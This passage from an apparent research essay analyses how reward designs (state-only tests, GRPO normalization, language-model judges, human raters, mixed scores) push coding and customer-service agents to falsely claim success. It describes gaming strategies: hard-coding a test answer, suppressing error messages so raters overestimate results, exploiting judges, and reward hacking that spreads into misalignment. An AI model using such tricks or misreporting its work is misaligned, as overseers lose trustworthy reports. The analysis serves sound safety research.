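In DeepSWE, the agent calls the finish tool to declare that it is done. If it runs out of time, steps or context first, the training system leaves the attempt out of the update. Let $c$ be the probability that the code passes and $b$ the baseline, which is the average reward of the other attempts at the same bug. A submitted attempt gets an average advantage of $c - b$, while one that hits a limit has no effect, so training favours calling the tool only when $c > b$. If half of the other attempts pass and the agent has just seen the 29 February test fail, submitting has an average advantage of −0.5. The agent would do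 better to keep working until its budget runs out.

Together AI adopted this rule because an agent may make a correct change by chance, without knowing it, and then edit unrelated files. Rewarding such attempts would reinforce the aimless edits too. According to the company, the rule prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward during training and encouraged agents to test their work before submitting it. In this case, a reward based on tests alone does push agents to declare success accurately.

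In the recipe of Song and colleagues, by contrast, passing code earns only half the reward if time or steps run out, and failing code earns nothing either way. An agent near its limit should therefore always declare that it has finished, however unlikely its code is to pass.

In both recipes, the pressure is on ending the attempt, not on the wording of the message. An agent that submits failing code gets the same reward whichever of the four date-parser messages it attaches. That changes if the surrounding software, the harness, reacts to the wording. For example, the harness might give the agent more time whenever it admits a failure. If the agent fixes the bug in that time in one case out of five, an admission earns 0.2 on average and a false claim earns nothing, so training favours honesty even though the reward depends only on the tests. If the harness instead discards the agent's changes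 whenever the report says the work failed, an unsure agent loses its chance of a reward by reporting failure, and training favours claiming success at any confidence above zero.

### Length

A deduction for long attempts also makes the reward depend on the report, since the report adds to the length. Writing "Done." takes fewer tokens than honestly explaining which test fails and why, so it loses less reward. The effect is usually small. If a developer deducts 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, an admission that is 30 tokens longer lowers the reward by 0.0003 points.

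The length deduction matters more when four attempts at a task all fail and their rewards differ only because of length. Standard GRPO then divides these tiny differences by their spread, which produces advantages of ordinary size. But the attempts also vary in length because the agent did more work in some than in others. If their lengths typically vary by 3,000 tokens, 30 extra tokens in the report shift the advantage by only about 0.01.

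Even without a deduction, the original version of GRPO has a length bias, which Together AI says makes incorrect responses longer. The algorithm divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so it discourages each token less in a long failed attempt than in a short one. This happens to favour a detailed admission over "Done.", but 30 extra tokens in a 20,000-token attempt weaken the update by only 0.15%. DeepSWE avoids both problems by dividing every attempt's update by the same maximum length and not dividing by the spread.

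### Habits that grow without a reward

Training can change a model's behaviour even when the average gradient is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

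Training on random rewards also changed the model's style. The share of its answers containing Python code rose from 65% to over 90%, although the model could not run code. Answers with code were right more often than answers without it, which explains some of the gain in accuracy. When every attempt instead received a reward of 0, all gradients were zero and the model did not change, as expected.

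Neither a random reward nor a state-only reward depends on what the agent's closing message says. If random rewards can make a common habit nearly universal, state-only training might do the same to a habit of claiming success. How likely this is depends on why the habit grew under random rewards.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. With a 20% limit, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its starting value. A token that starts at 50% can rise to 60%, but one that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so common habits can increase more. When they removed clipping, code use no longer rose in the same way, and the gain in accuracy was no longer reliable.

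Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their experiments with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it and could decline with it. They calculate that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They find that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but that this doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

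Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training on spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced this to a group of layers that retrieve memorized answers. If memorization were the whole explanation, we could learn little about reports from the result, because the model can't have memorized a closing message about a new bug.

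Memorization does not seem to fully explain the gains. Chen and colleagues saw similar gains in a version of Llama, a different model family, but not in a weaker Qwen model that may also have seen the questions. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the same model, saved at different points in its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs on one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The later version's results varied widely between runs, and its best run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%.

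These experiments tested mathematics and did not measure how models report outcomes. They make it plausible that a reporting habit could change under a reward that doesn't depend on it, but not that it would reliably change in one direction. Shao and colleagues found that most models outside the Qwen family gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. When they rewarded Python code directly, the Qwen model's code use rose to over 99% in 20 steps. It rose more gradually under random rewards. By analogy, a grader that rewards claims of success should change reporting faster and more predictably than a reward that amplifies a reporting habit by accident.

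The clipping explanation, even if correct, may not apply to reports after a failure. With random rewards, the same message sometimes gets a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one. With a reward of 0 or 1 for passing tests, a failed attempt never gets a positive advantage, so the direct effect of an update is always to make its report less likely, and clipping limits decreases instead of increases. If the model claims success after 90% of failures, admissions are rare, so each one produces a large proportional decrease, which clipping limits. The smaller decreases in the common claim are not clipped. This reasoning is based on the algorithm rather than on measurements, but it implies that clipping would slightly favour admissions after failures and reinforce the usual claim after successes.

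### Shared weights

The zero-gradient result applies only to the report's tokens. Edits, commands and the reasoning behind them affect the final state, so training changes the weights that produce them. The same weights produce the report, so a change that helps the agent fix bugs could also alter how it describes its failures.

A reward that reads only the final state could make an agent's reports more or less accurate. Together AI noticed that its agent learned to think through unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its changes might break. An agent that runs more tests has better evidence for its report. On the other hand, if the first fix usually works, training might reinforce a habit of treating the job as finished after one quick check, and the agent could then report a failed fix with the same confidence. Smyth and colleagues note that a single reward at the end of an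 attempt can reinforce behaviour that nobody evaluated, but that this does not inherently favour overclaiming.

A drift penalty limits such side effects because it also applies to the report's tokens. The exact optimum leaves the reports unchanged only if the model can adjust its behaviour in each situation separately. A real network shares weights across situations, so training may cause some drift in its reports if the same weight changes help it fix more bugs.

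To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to measure false claims before and after state-only training. Together AI's account of DeepSWE gives solve rates, response lengths and step counts, but not how often the agent claimed success after failing. Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming in finished models but did not test whether training pressure had caused it.

DeepSWE would be a good subject for such an experiment, since Together AI has released its data, code and training logs. Researchers could collect transcripts of failed attempts, cut each one off just before the closing message, and have both the original Qwen3-32B and the trained agent write the ending. Using the same transcripts would prevent the trained agent's higher solve rate from affecting the comparison. A second training run could exclude the report's tokens from the update. If the rate of false claims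 changed in that run too, the cause would have to be the shared weights. A single run of each kind would not be enough, given the differences Mao and colleagues found between runs.

### When the agent fakes the state

An agent can make the tests pass without doing the task. In the date-parser example, it could add a line that returns the expected answer for the one February date in the test suite. All 40 tests would then pass, and the reward would be 1.

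The report "all 40 tests now pass" would be true, but "I fixed the date parser" would be false because other leap days would still fail. Comparing either report with the test results would reveal no contradiction. Someone would have to read the code or the transcript, or try another date, to notice the false claim.

A state-only reward reinforces the trick but gives the agent nothing extra for hiding it. An agent that writes "all 40 tests pass, but I hard-coded the February date" gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that omits the hard-coding, so the model's existing habits determine what it discloses. Misleading reports can still become much more common if training makes the tricks more common. If an agent conceals 70% of its tricks throughout training while the share of attempts that use one rises from 1% to 20%, the share of attempts with a misleading report rises from 0.7% to 14%.

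Learning to cheat on tests may also change a model more broadly. Smyth and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's real coding environments became generally misaligned. Standard safety training based on human preferences removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

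If this finding extends to reports, an agent could learn to misreport from a reward that doesn't depend on its reports. The agent would earn the reward by faking tests, and the dishonesty would spread to its reports through the shared weights. As Smyth and colleagues summarize it, the finding concerns misalignment in general, so it makes this route plausible but doesn't show how often it leads to false reports. The failure of safety training in agentic tests is especially relevant because agents report on their own work in that setting.

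## How a report reaches the reward

A test suite can determine the reward for a bug fix, but many agent tasks have no such test, so graders tend to read what the agent wrote. The grader may be a language model, a person, or a reward model trained on people's ratings. Developers may also collect attempts that look successful and train the model to imitate them. A report can affect the reward even if no grader reads it, because a later step, such as a merge, may depend on its claims. In some tasks, such as research questions and reviews, the report is all the agent produces.

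### Language-model judges

A report affects the reward most directly when a language model reads the attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured how well current models judge success on attempts whose real outcome a program had already checked.

Most of the attempts came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state with the correct one. Of 9,876 attempts by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failures for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that admit failure, such as "unable to process". The agent only claimed completion in 36% of failures, only admitted failure in 44%, and did both or neither in the rest. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was above 40% in airline and retail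 tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the state. Because telecom was the only domain where the user could do this, Advani does not claim that the user's check caused the difference.

Phrase matching can mislabel an honest agent. For example, an agent might truthfully report that it cancelled a booking and still fail the task because it issued the wrong refund. This seems fairly uncommon, since a person who read 100 of the attempts labelled as false successes confirmed 92 of them. A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field. When agents declared a status on a failed attempt, they declared success 76% of the time. Those agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

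Advani then had five language models judge a sample of the tau2-bench attempts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could barely tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, it rated the false success as more likely to be a failure at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a developer rejected the fifth of attempts that it rated most likely to be failures, 75% of false successes would still get through, compared with 80% if the developer rejected a fifth at random.

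The judges recognized failures more easily when the agent had admitted them. When they compared an admitted failure with a failure reported as a success, they rated the admitted one as worse in 70% to 82% of pairs. Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A reward from such a judge would be lower for an honest admission than for a false claim of success.

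But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges preferred false successes under every prompt, including one that showed them only the user's requests and the tool outputs. Admitted failures must therefore look worse in the tool record too, perhaps because agents are more likely to admit failure after a visible error.

In a smaller experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success and changed nothing else, as the definition of report-dependence requires. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of the 45 cases where the original message explicitly admitted failure. If every change favoured the false claim and an accepted attempt received a reward of 1, the gain from misreporting would be about 0.24. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between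 0.14 and 0.39.

Advani studied judges as monitors and did not train an agent on their verdicts. An agent in training could do better than GPT-4o's rewrites because it would try many wordings and keep those that worked.

Hiding the closing message from the judge would remove much of this gain. A judge that is poor at spotting failures would still accept a lot of failed work, but it would do so equally often whether the agent claimed success or admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached its best score, the 64% above, without the closing message. The agent could still make false claims in its earlier messages, so a developer would have to remove those too.

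### Checking a claim against the transcript

It is tempting to think that a judge with the full transcript would be hard to fool. But the transcript helps only if the judge compares the claim with it. Suppose the transcript contains evidence against a false claim with probability $e$, and the judge finds that evidence and compares it with the claim with probability $v$. If the judge accepts every claim it doesn't find evidence against, the acceptance rate is

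$$q = 1 - e\,v$$

With $e = 0.9$ and $v = 0.3$, the judge accepts 73% of false claims. Giving the judge a complete record ($e = 1$) lowers this only to 70%. Raising $v$ to 0.8 while keeping $e$ at 0.9 lowers it to 28%.

Advani's results suggest that $v$ is often the problem. Judges who also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, did no better than the best judge without it. A checklist of things to verify did not change Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, trained on labelled attempts, scored about 85% on tasks it had not seen, compared with 64% for the best judge on the same scale. The transcripts therefore contain usable evidence that the judges missed.

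This classifier would not necessarily make a good grader, because it learned how a particular set of models tend to write when they fail and doesn't check whether a refund exists. An agent trained against it could learn to write differently. A similar classifier's output changed for 10 of the 50 rewritten messages.

Smyth and colleagues do not rely on the judge to search the transcript. They ask agents to review a set of files, and a program works out from the tool calls which files' contents the agent saw. The judge receives this list and the agent's account of its review, but not the transcript. It only has to check whether the agent claims to have read a file that isn't on the list. This works for claims that a program can verify, such as which files an agent opened or which tests it ran. It would not reveal whether the agent understood the files.

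### People who see part of the work

A person who rates an agent's work often sees only a small part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent would learn from such ratings. In their model, an attempt passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ with true value $G(\vec{s})$. The rater sees only an observation $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. The value that the rater assigns to the attempt is

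$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\; G(\vec{s}\,')$$

If the developer collects enough comparisons and assumes the rater saw everything, training finds the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the one with the highest average $G$.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. The agent can suppress error messages when it runs the CUDA installer, and a hidden failure is worth $r$ points less to the rater than a visible one.

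Suppose the CUDA installation fails. If the error is visible, the rater values the attempt at 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent suppressed the error, the log shows that the drivers installed and contains nothing about CUDA. The rater believes with probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped after the drivers. The silent log is therefore worth

$$p_H(1 - 5 - r) + (1 - p_H)\cdot 1 = 1 - p_H(5 + r)$$

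Hiding the error pays if this is more than −4, which is the case when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, hiding the error earns the agent more reward unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. A rater who thinks both explanations are equally likely values the silent log at −2, which is 2 points more than the visible error, even though the attempt is worth −5. With $r = 0$, hiding earns more unless the rater is certain that silence means a hidden failure. The agent makes no false statement here, so it is being rewarded for omission.

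Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the rater overestimate its results more on average and also looks better to the rater. In a second failure, *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates its results less. They prove that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the first policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

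Because of overjustification, a more suspicious rater is not always better. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values this at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors visible is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, both in the rater's estimate and in reality. Training would therefore teach the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

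Lang and colleagues confirmed the thresholds in small simulations with an artificial rater, not with people or language models. They deliberately left out agents that tell the rater what happened. In their model, what the rater observes depends only on the state of the environment, so applying the theory to written reports is an extension. The extension seems natural, since a closing message can count as one more file that the rater sees. A rater who reads only that message sees very little of what happened, and the agent controls everything the rater sees.

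The theory also takes the rater's beliefs as given. If the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, apparent and true value coincide, and the incentive disappears. Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic. The same exception arises in the cheap-talk models, where a rational receiver discounts the sender's claims.

### Reward models trained on ratings

Asking a person to rate every attempt in reinforcement learning would be too expensive, so developers usually train a reward model on a smaller set of ratings. The raters' mistakes continue to affect training after the raters have finished.

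The standard method assumes that a rater prefers message $m$ to message $m'$ with probability

$$P(m \succ m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(m) - R(m'))}}$$

If raters choose a false claim of success over an admission of failure in a fraction $f$ of comparisons, the fitted reward model scores the false claim higher by $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$. This difference is the gain from misreporting, and it equals 0.41 when $f = 0.6$. With a drift penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a model that originally claimed success after 20% of failures would do so after 94%. Real reward scales and penalties differ, but a modest preference among raters can lead an agent to misreport nearly every failure.

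Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with such reward models makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, read long passages, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. One reward model came from ratings of such arguments, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Before and after training, 35 evaluators judged the model's answers to a sample of 250 questions, with three minutes for each.

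Training increased the evaluators' approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points with the two reward models, but the model's accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the results were:

| Reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
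| Two easy unit tests (programming) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model trained on ratings of arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The evaluators said the arguments had become more consistent and the fabricated evidence more convincing. If the result is right, training can raise the acceptance rate $q$, so $q$ isn't a fixed property of the grader.

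In the programming result in the last row, no message influenced the reward. The model earned 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, a rule Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how people check code quickly. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read, so the evaluators were misled by the final state rather than by a report.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. In the question-answering task, this reward depended on the chosen answer and not on the argument for it, so it was roughly equivalent to a state-only reward. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it did under the reward models, though this comparison used a smaller sample of 160 questions.

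These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the evidence may come from major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, though this doesn't settle the other experiments. In a LessWrong post about the critique, they say they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Until someone repeats the study with a corrected setup, its error rates are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. The argument of Lang and colleagues does not depend on these results.

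### Filters on training data

Developers also filter past attempts and train models on those that seem to have succeeded. This involves no explicit reward, but when a model learns to imitate its own kept attempts, the first update follows the same gradient as a reward of 1 for each kept attempt and 0 for each discarded one. If the report influences which attempts the filter keeps, it influences what the model learns.

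Suppose a model claims success after a share $x$ of its failures, and the filter keeps false claims with probability $q$ and admissions with probability $h$. Among the failed attempts that remain in the training data, the share with a false claim is

$$x' = \frac{x\,q}{x\,q + (1-x)\,h}$$

With $x = 0.2$, $q = 0.3$ and $h = 0.05$, this is 60%, three times the original rate. If the filter discards every admission, the figure is 100%, however few false claims get through, because every failed attempt left for the model to imitate ends with a claim of success.

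Song and colleagues filtered by running the tests, so the agent's wording had no effect on the filter. Filtering on the agent's own declaration of success would take less work but would be much less reliable. In the two AppWorld agent designs that sometimes declare failure, Advani counted 2,014 declarations of success, of which 1,425 (71%) were false. A developer who trusted those declarations would train mostly on failures. The other two designs declared success every time they finished, so filtering on their declarations would remove none of their finished runs.

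### Later steps that act on the report

A report can affect the reward even when the grader looks only at the final state, if someone acts on the report before grading. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 if its code ends up in the main version of a project. A reviewer, human or AI, merges 60% of pull requests whose descriptions claim that all tests pass and 10% of those that admit a failing test. Falsely claiming that all tests pass then raises the agent's expected reward from 0.1 to 0.6. The developer could remove this incentive by making the merge depend on a fresh test run.

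Notes for later sessions can create a similar path, although they may also reward honesty. Suppose an agent leaves a memory file for the session that will continue its work on the date parser. If the file mentions the failing 29 February test, the next session fixes it one time in four. If the file describes the parser as finished, the next session never looks. Whether honesty pays then depends on how the developer assigns the reward:

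- If a test suite at the end determines the reward for both sessions, the honest note earns 0.25 more.
- If each session earns 1 for every task it marks as done, the false note earns 1 more.
- If each session earns a reward only for the tests that pass when it ends, the note makes no difference, because its benefit comes too late to count.

Rewards that look quite similar can therefore differ in whether an honest or a dishonest version of the same note gets more reward. A developer who trains each session separately should be especially careful, because an agent that leaves accurate notes gets no credit for the work they save in later sessions.

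### When the report is the work

When the task is to answer a research question or write a review, the text may be the only final state. The text is then both the work and the report, so no state-only reward is possible. Even a program that checks the answer against an answer key has to read the answer. The proof that the report's gradient averages to zero no longer applies, because changing the text changes the result.

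Part of such a report can still describe the work separately. A code review might list three bugs and add that the agent read all 12 files. A grader could score the bug list without seeing the sentence about the files, or check that sentence against the tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues do. The grader can't separate the bug list from the work in this way, because leaving out a bug makes the review itself worse, not just the description of it.

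An agent can learn to claim too much even if the grader makes no mistakes. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring rule for guessing.

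All the training problems had answers. Shi and colleagues then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a crucial number removed. Across three test sets, the trained models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of the time. They report that training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases.

They next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. After this training, three of the four models declined to answer between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions. These included factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical, so the models had learned something more general than how to spot a flawed equation.

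Along with the improvement, accuracy on answerable problems fell, usually by no more than 5 points but by 3 to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. Some of this loss may come from the training data. A language model had generated the unanswerable problems, and when Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about one in eight was not a valid unanswerable problem. When such a problem had a solution, training rewarded the model for declining a question it could have answered.

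The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the mathematical questions, declining at most 4% of them after the same training. This may be because it almost never wrote "I don't know" during training, so the reward had little to reinforce. If so, rewarding admissions will not be enough for an agent that never makes them, and developers would first have to show it examples.

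## Mixed rewards

A judge that reads the report can score things that a test suite misses, such as whether the agent answered the user's question. Some developers therefore combine the two. Let $S$ be 1 if the final state passes its check and 0 if it fails, and let $J$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Whether a false claim raises the agent's reward depends on how developers combine $S$ and $J$.

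### Adding the two scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = wS + (1-w)J$$

Once the task has failed, $S$ is 0 whatever the agent writes, so only the judge's term can separate a false claim from an admission. The gain from misreporting is

$$G = (1-w)\,G_J$$

where $G_J$ is the gain under the judge alone. Suppose the state check has a weight of 0.9, and the judge accepts 60% of false claims and gives 0.1 for an admission, with no penalty. The judge's own gain is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the gain under the mixed reward is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A higher $w$ brings the gain closer to zero, but a false claim still pays at any weight below 1.

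The effect of a 0.05 gain depends on whether there is a drift penalty. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that claims success after 20% of failures, the optimal policy claims success after 29% of failures, compared with 97% under the judge alone. Without a penalty, the model moves toward false claims a tenth as fast as it would under the judge alone, but nothing limits how far it goes.

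The weights also mean little unless both scores use the same scale. If a judge scores from 0 to 10, a weight of 0.1 still lets its score add up to 1 point to the reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training with two rewards of very different sizes. Adding them before normalization let one dominate the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and lowered the model's accuracy.

### How normalization cancels the weight

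Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If every attempt in a group fails, each reward is just $(1-w)J_i$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1-w)(J_i - \bar J)}{(1-w)\,\sigma_J} = \frac{J_i - \bar J}{\sigma_J}$$

where $\bar J$ and $\sigma_J$ are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores. The weight cancels, so a state check with 90% or even 99.9% of the weight has no effect on that group.

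Suppose $w = 0.9$ and all eight attempts at a task fail. If four make false claims that the judge accepts, they get a reward of 0.1 each, and if the other four admit the failure, they get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the false claims get an advantage of +1 and the admissions get −1. Without the state check, the rewards would be 1 and 0, but the advantages would be the same.

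The state check matters again if some attempts succeed. Suppose four succeed and earn 1.0, two make false claims that are accepted and earn 0.1, and two admit failure and earn 0. The standard deviation is now about 0.48, so after dividing by it, the rewards for the false claims and the admissions differ by only 0.21.

| Group of eight attempts, $w = 0.9$ | Successes | Accepted false claims | Admissions | Gap between false claims and admissions |
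|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | none | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Four succeed | +1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | 0.21 |

These figures are derived from GRPO's formula, not measured. They imply that the pressure to misreport is strongest on hard tasks, where whole groups fail. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt passes with probability 0.1, all eight attempts in a group get the same result 43% of the time, almost always because they all fail. With a probability of 0.05, the figure is 66%. Such groups have no effect on the model when the reward is only a pass-or-fail state check. If a developer adds a small judged term, these groups do affect the model, but only through what the judge scores.

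That recipe avoids silent groups by giving partial credit for each requested check that the final state satisfies, which would also reduce a judge's influence. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, but four satisfy 3 of 12 checks and the other four satisfy 6. If two attempts in each set of four make false claims that the judge accepts and the other two admit failure, the gap between the two kinds of report falls from 2 to about 0.8. That is still nearly four times the gap in the group with four successes.

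Normalization can reverse an incentive. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per task, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose both attempts fail, and one claims success while the other admits the failure. The judge accepts 60% of false claims and gives 0.7 for an admission, so honesty earns 0.1 more on average. But the false claim scores higher 60% of the time, and every comparison counts equally however large the difference, so training favours the false claim. Setting the reward for admissions just above the acceptance rate, as in this example, would therefore have the opposite effect to the one the formula for $G$ predicts.

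### Algorithms without this division

Several variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which only subtracts the group's mean reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that Reinforce Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts, gives the same advantages up to a constant factor. Song and colleagues also subtract this average for their bug-fixing agent, and DeepSWE doesn't divide by the standard deviation either. With any of these methods, an accepted false claim and an admission differ by about 0.1 in both groups in the table, which is the difference the weight was meant to produce.

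Another variant, DAPO, changes which groups contribute to the update, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). With a mixed reward, a filter that drops groups with identical total rewards would keep the eight failures above, since their rewards are 0.1 and 0, while one that drops groups with identical state-check results would remove them.

*GDPO*, a paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), examines the loss of information. When two attempts are each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. If the two rewards are a state check and a judge, a false claim that the judge accepts beats an admission of failure by as much as a real fix does.

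Their remedy, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the weighted results and then rescales the totals across the whole batch. Before that final rescaling, false claims and admissions would be 0.2 apart in the all-failed group above, and 0.23 apart in the group with four successes if the judge also accepted the real successes. The weight on the judge therefore keeps its effect in both cases.

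Two experiments by Liu and colleagues are relevant to the derivation, although neither measured reports. In one, they trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, the model followed the format 76% of the time after training. Without the division, it never followed the format, although it called tools about as accurately. This is consistent with the idea that the division amplifies a small reward, but Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The result also shows a drawback of dropping the division, since a developer may want the model to learn the smaller reward.

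The other experiment is harder to explain by normalization alone. A mathematics model received one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often its answers exceeded the limit, even under GDPO, which applies the weights after normalizing. Liu and colleagues conclude that models optimize the easier reward almost regardless of its weight, unless the weight is very small. Writing "all 40 tests now pass" is much easier than fixing the February test, so a small weight on the judge may protect against misreporting less than its size suggests.

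### Multiplying the two scores

A developer can instead multiply the scores:

$$R = S \times J$$

After a failure, $S$ is 0 and so is the reward, so a false claim gains nothing even if the judge accepts it. Groups in which every attempt fails also have no effect on the model.

The judge still affects the reward when a fix works. Suppose it accepts 95% of confident claims about a working fix but only 70% of hedged ones. Hedging then lowers an agent's average reward by 0.25 if the fix works and makes no difference if it doesn't. An agent that gives its fix a one-in-five chance of working can expect 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 from a confident claim and 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 from a hedged one. The confident claim has the higher expected reward at any probability above zero, although at one in five it is false 80% of the time.

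So a product removes the incentive to lie about a failure the agent knows about, but it can leave an incentive to overstate uncertain work. Normalization makes this worse on easy tasks. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge rejects only the hedged reports, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference in score into advantages of ordinary size.

A judge can also reject successful work for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the report. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) quotes explanations from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for rejecting customer-service conversations that had passed an automatic check. In one, the agent made all three changes the customer had asked for, but it repeatedly sent a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy forbade. The objection is legitimate, but if the reward is the judge's score multiplied by the result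 of the check, the whole attempt would earn nothing, however honest the report.

Some rewards combine addition and multiplication. *CrossEnv* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks across several environments, adds up to 0.85 points for progress on checks of the task and subtracts points for broken constraints and invalid actions. It adds a bonus of 0.10, and up to 0.05 more for efficiency, only if every execution check passes and the final answer is valid. An agent that has failed a check therefore can't earn more by changing its final answer, but it keeps its credit for partial progress.

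Liu and colleagues tested this kind of gating in their mathematics experiment by giving the length reward only for correct answers. The model no longer sacrificed accuracy to meet the length limit early in training, and changing the weight had a more predictable effect. Similarly, a developer who wants clear reports could reward clarity only when the tests pass, instead of giving a small reward for it every time.

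Multiplication protects against false claims only if the state check can detect the failure. *Gaia2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a verifier that used a language model as a judge for some of its checks. The agent learned to exploit this judge in search tasks, which require only one action that changes anything and so leave little else to check. It filled its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept attempts it should have rejected. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

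### The scoring rule of τ-bench

τ-bench, a test from the software company Sierra, is a widely used example of a multiplied score. An agent handles simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a price. The score is 1 if every required check passes and 0 otherwise.

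A text search checks very little of a report. An agent that issues the right refund and mentions the right amount can add any number of false statements without lowering its score. If it issues the wrong refund, it scores 0 regardless of its message.

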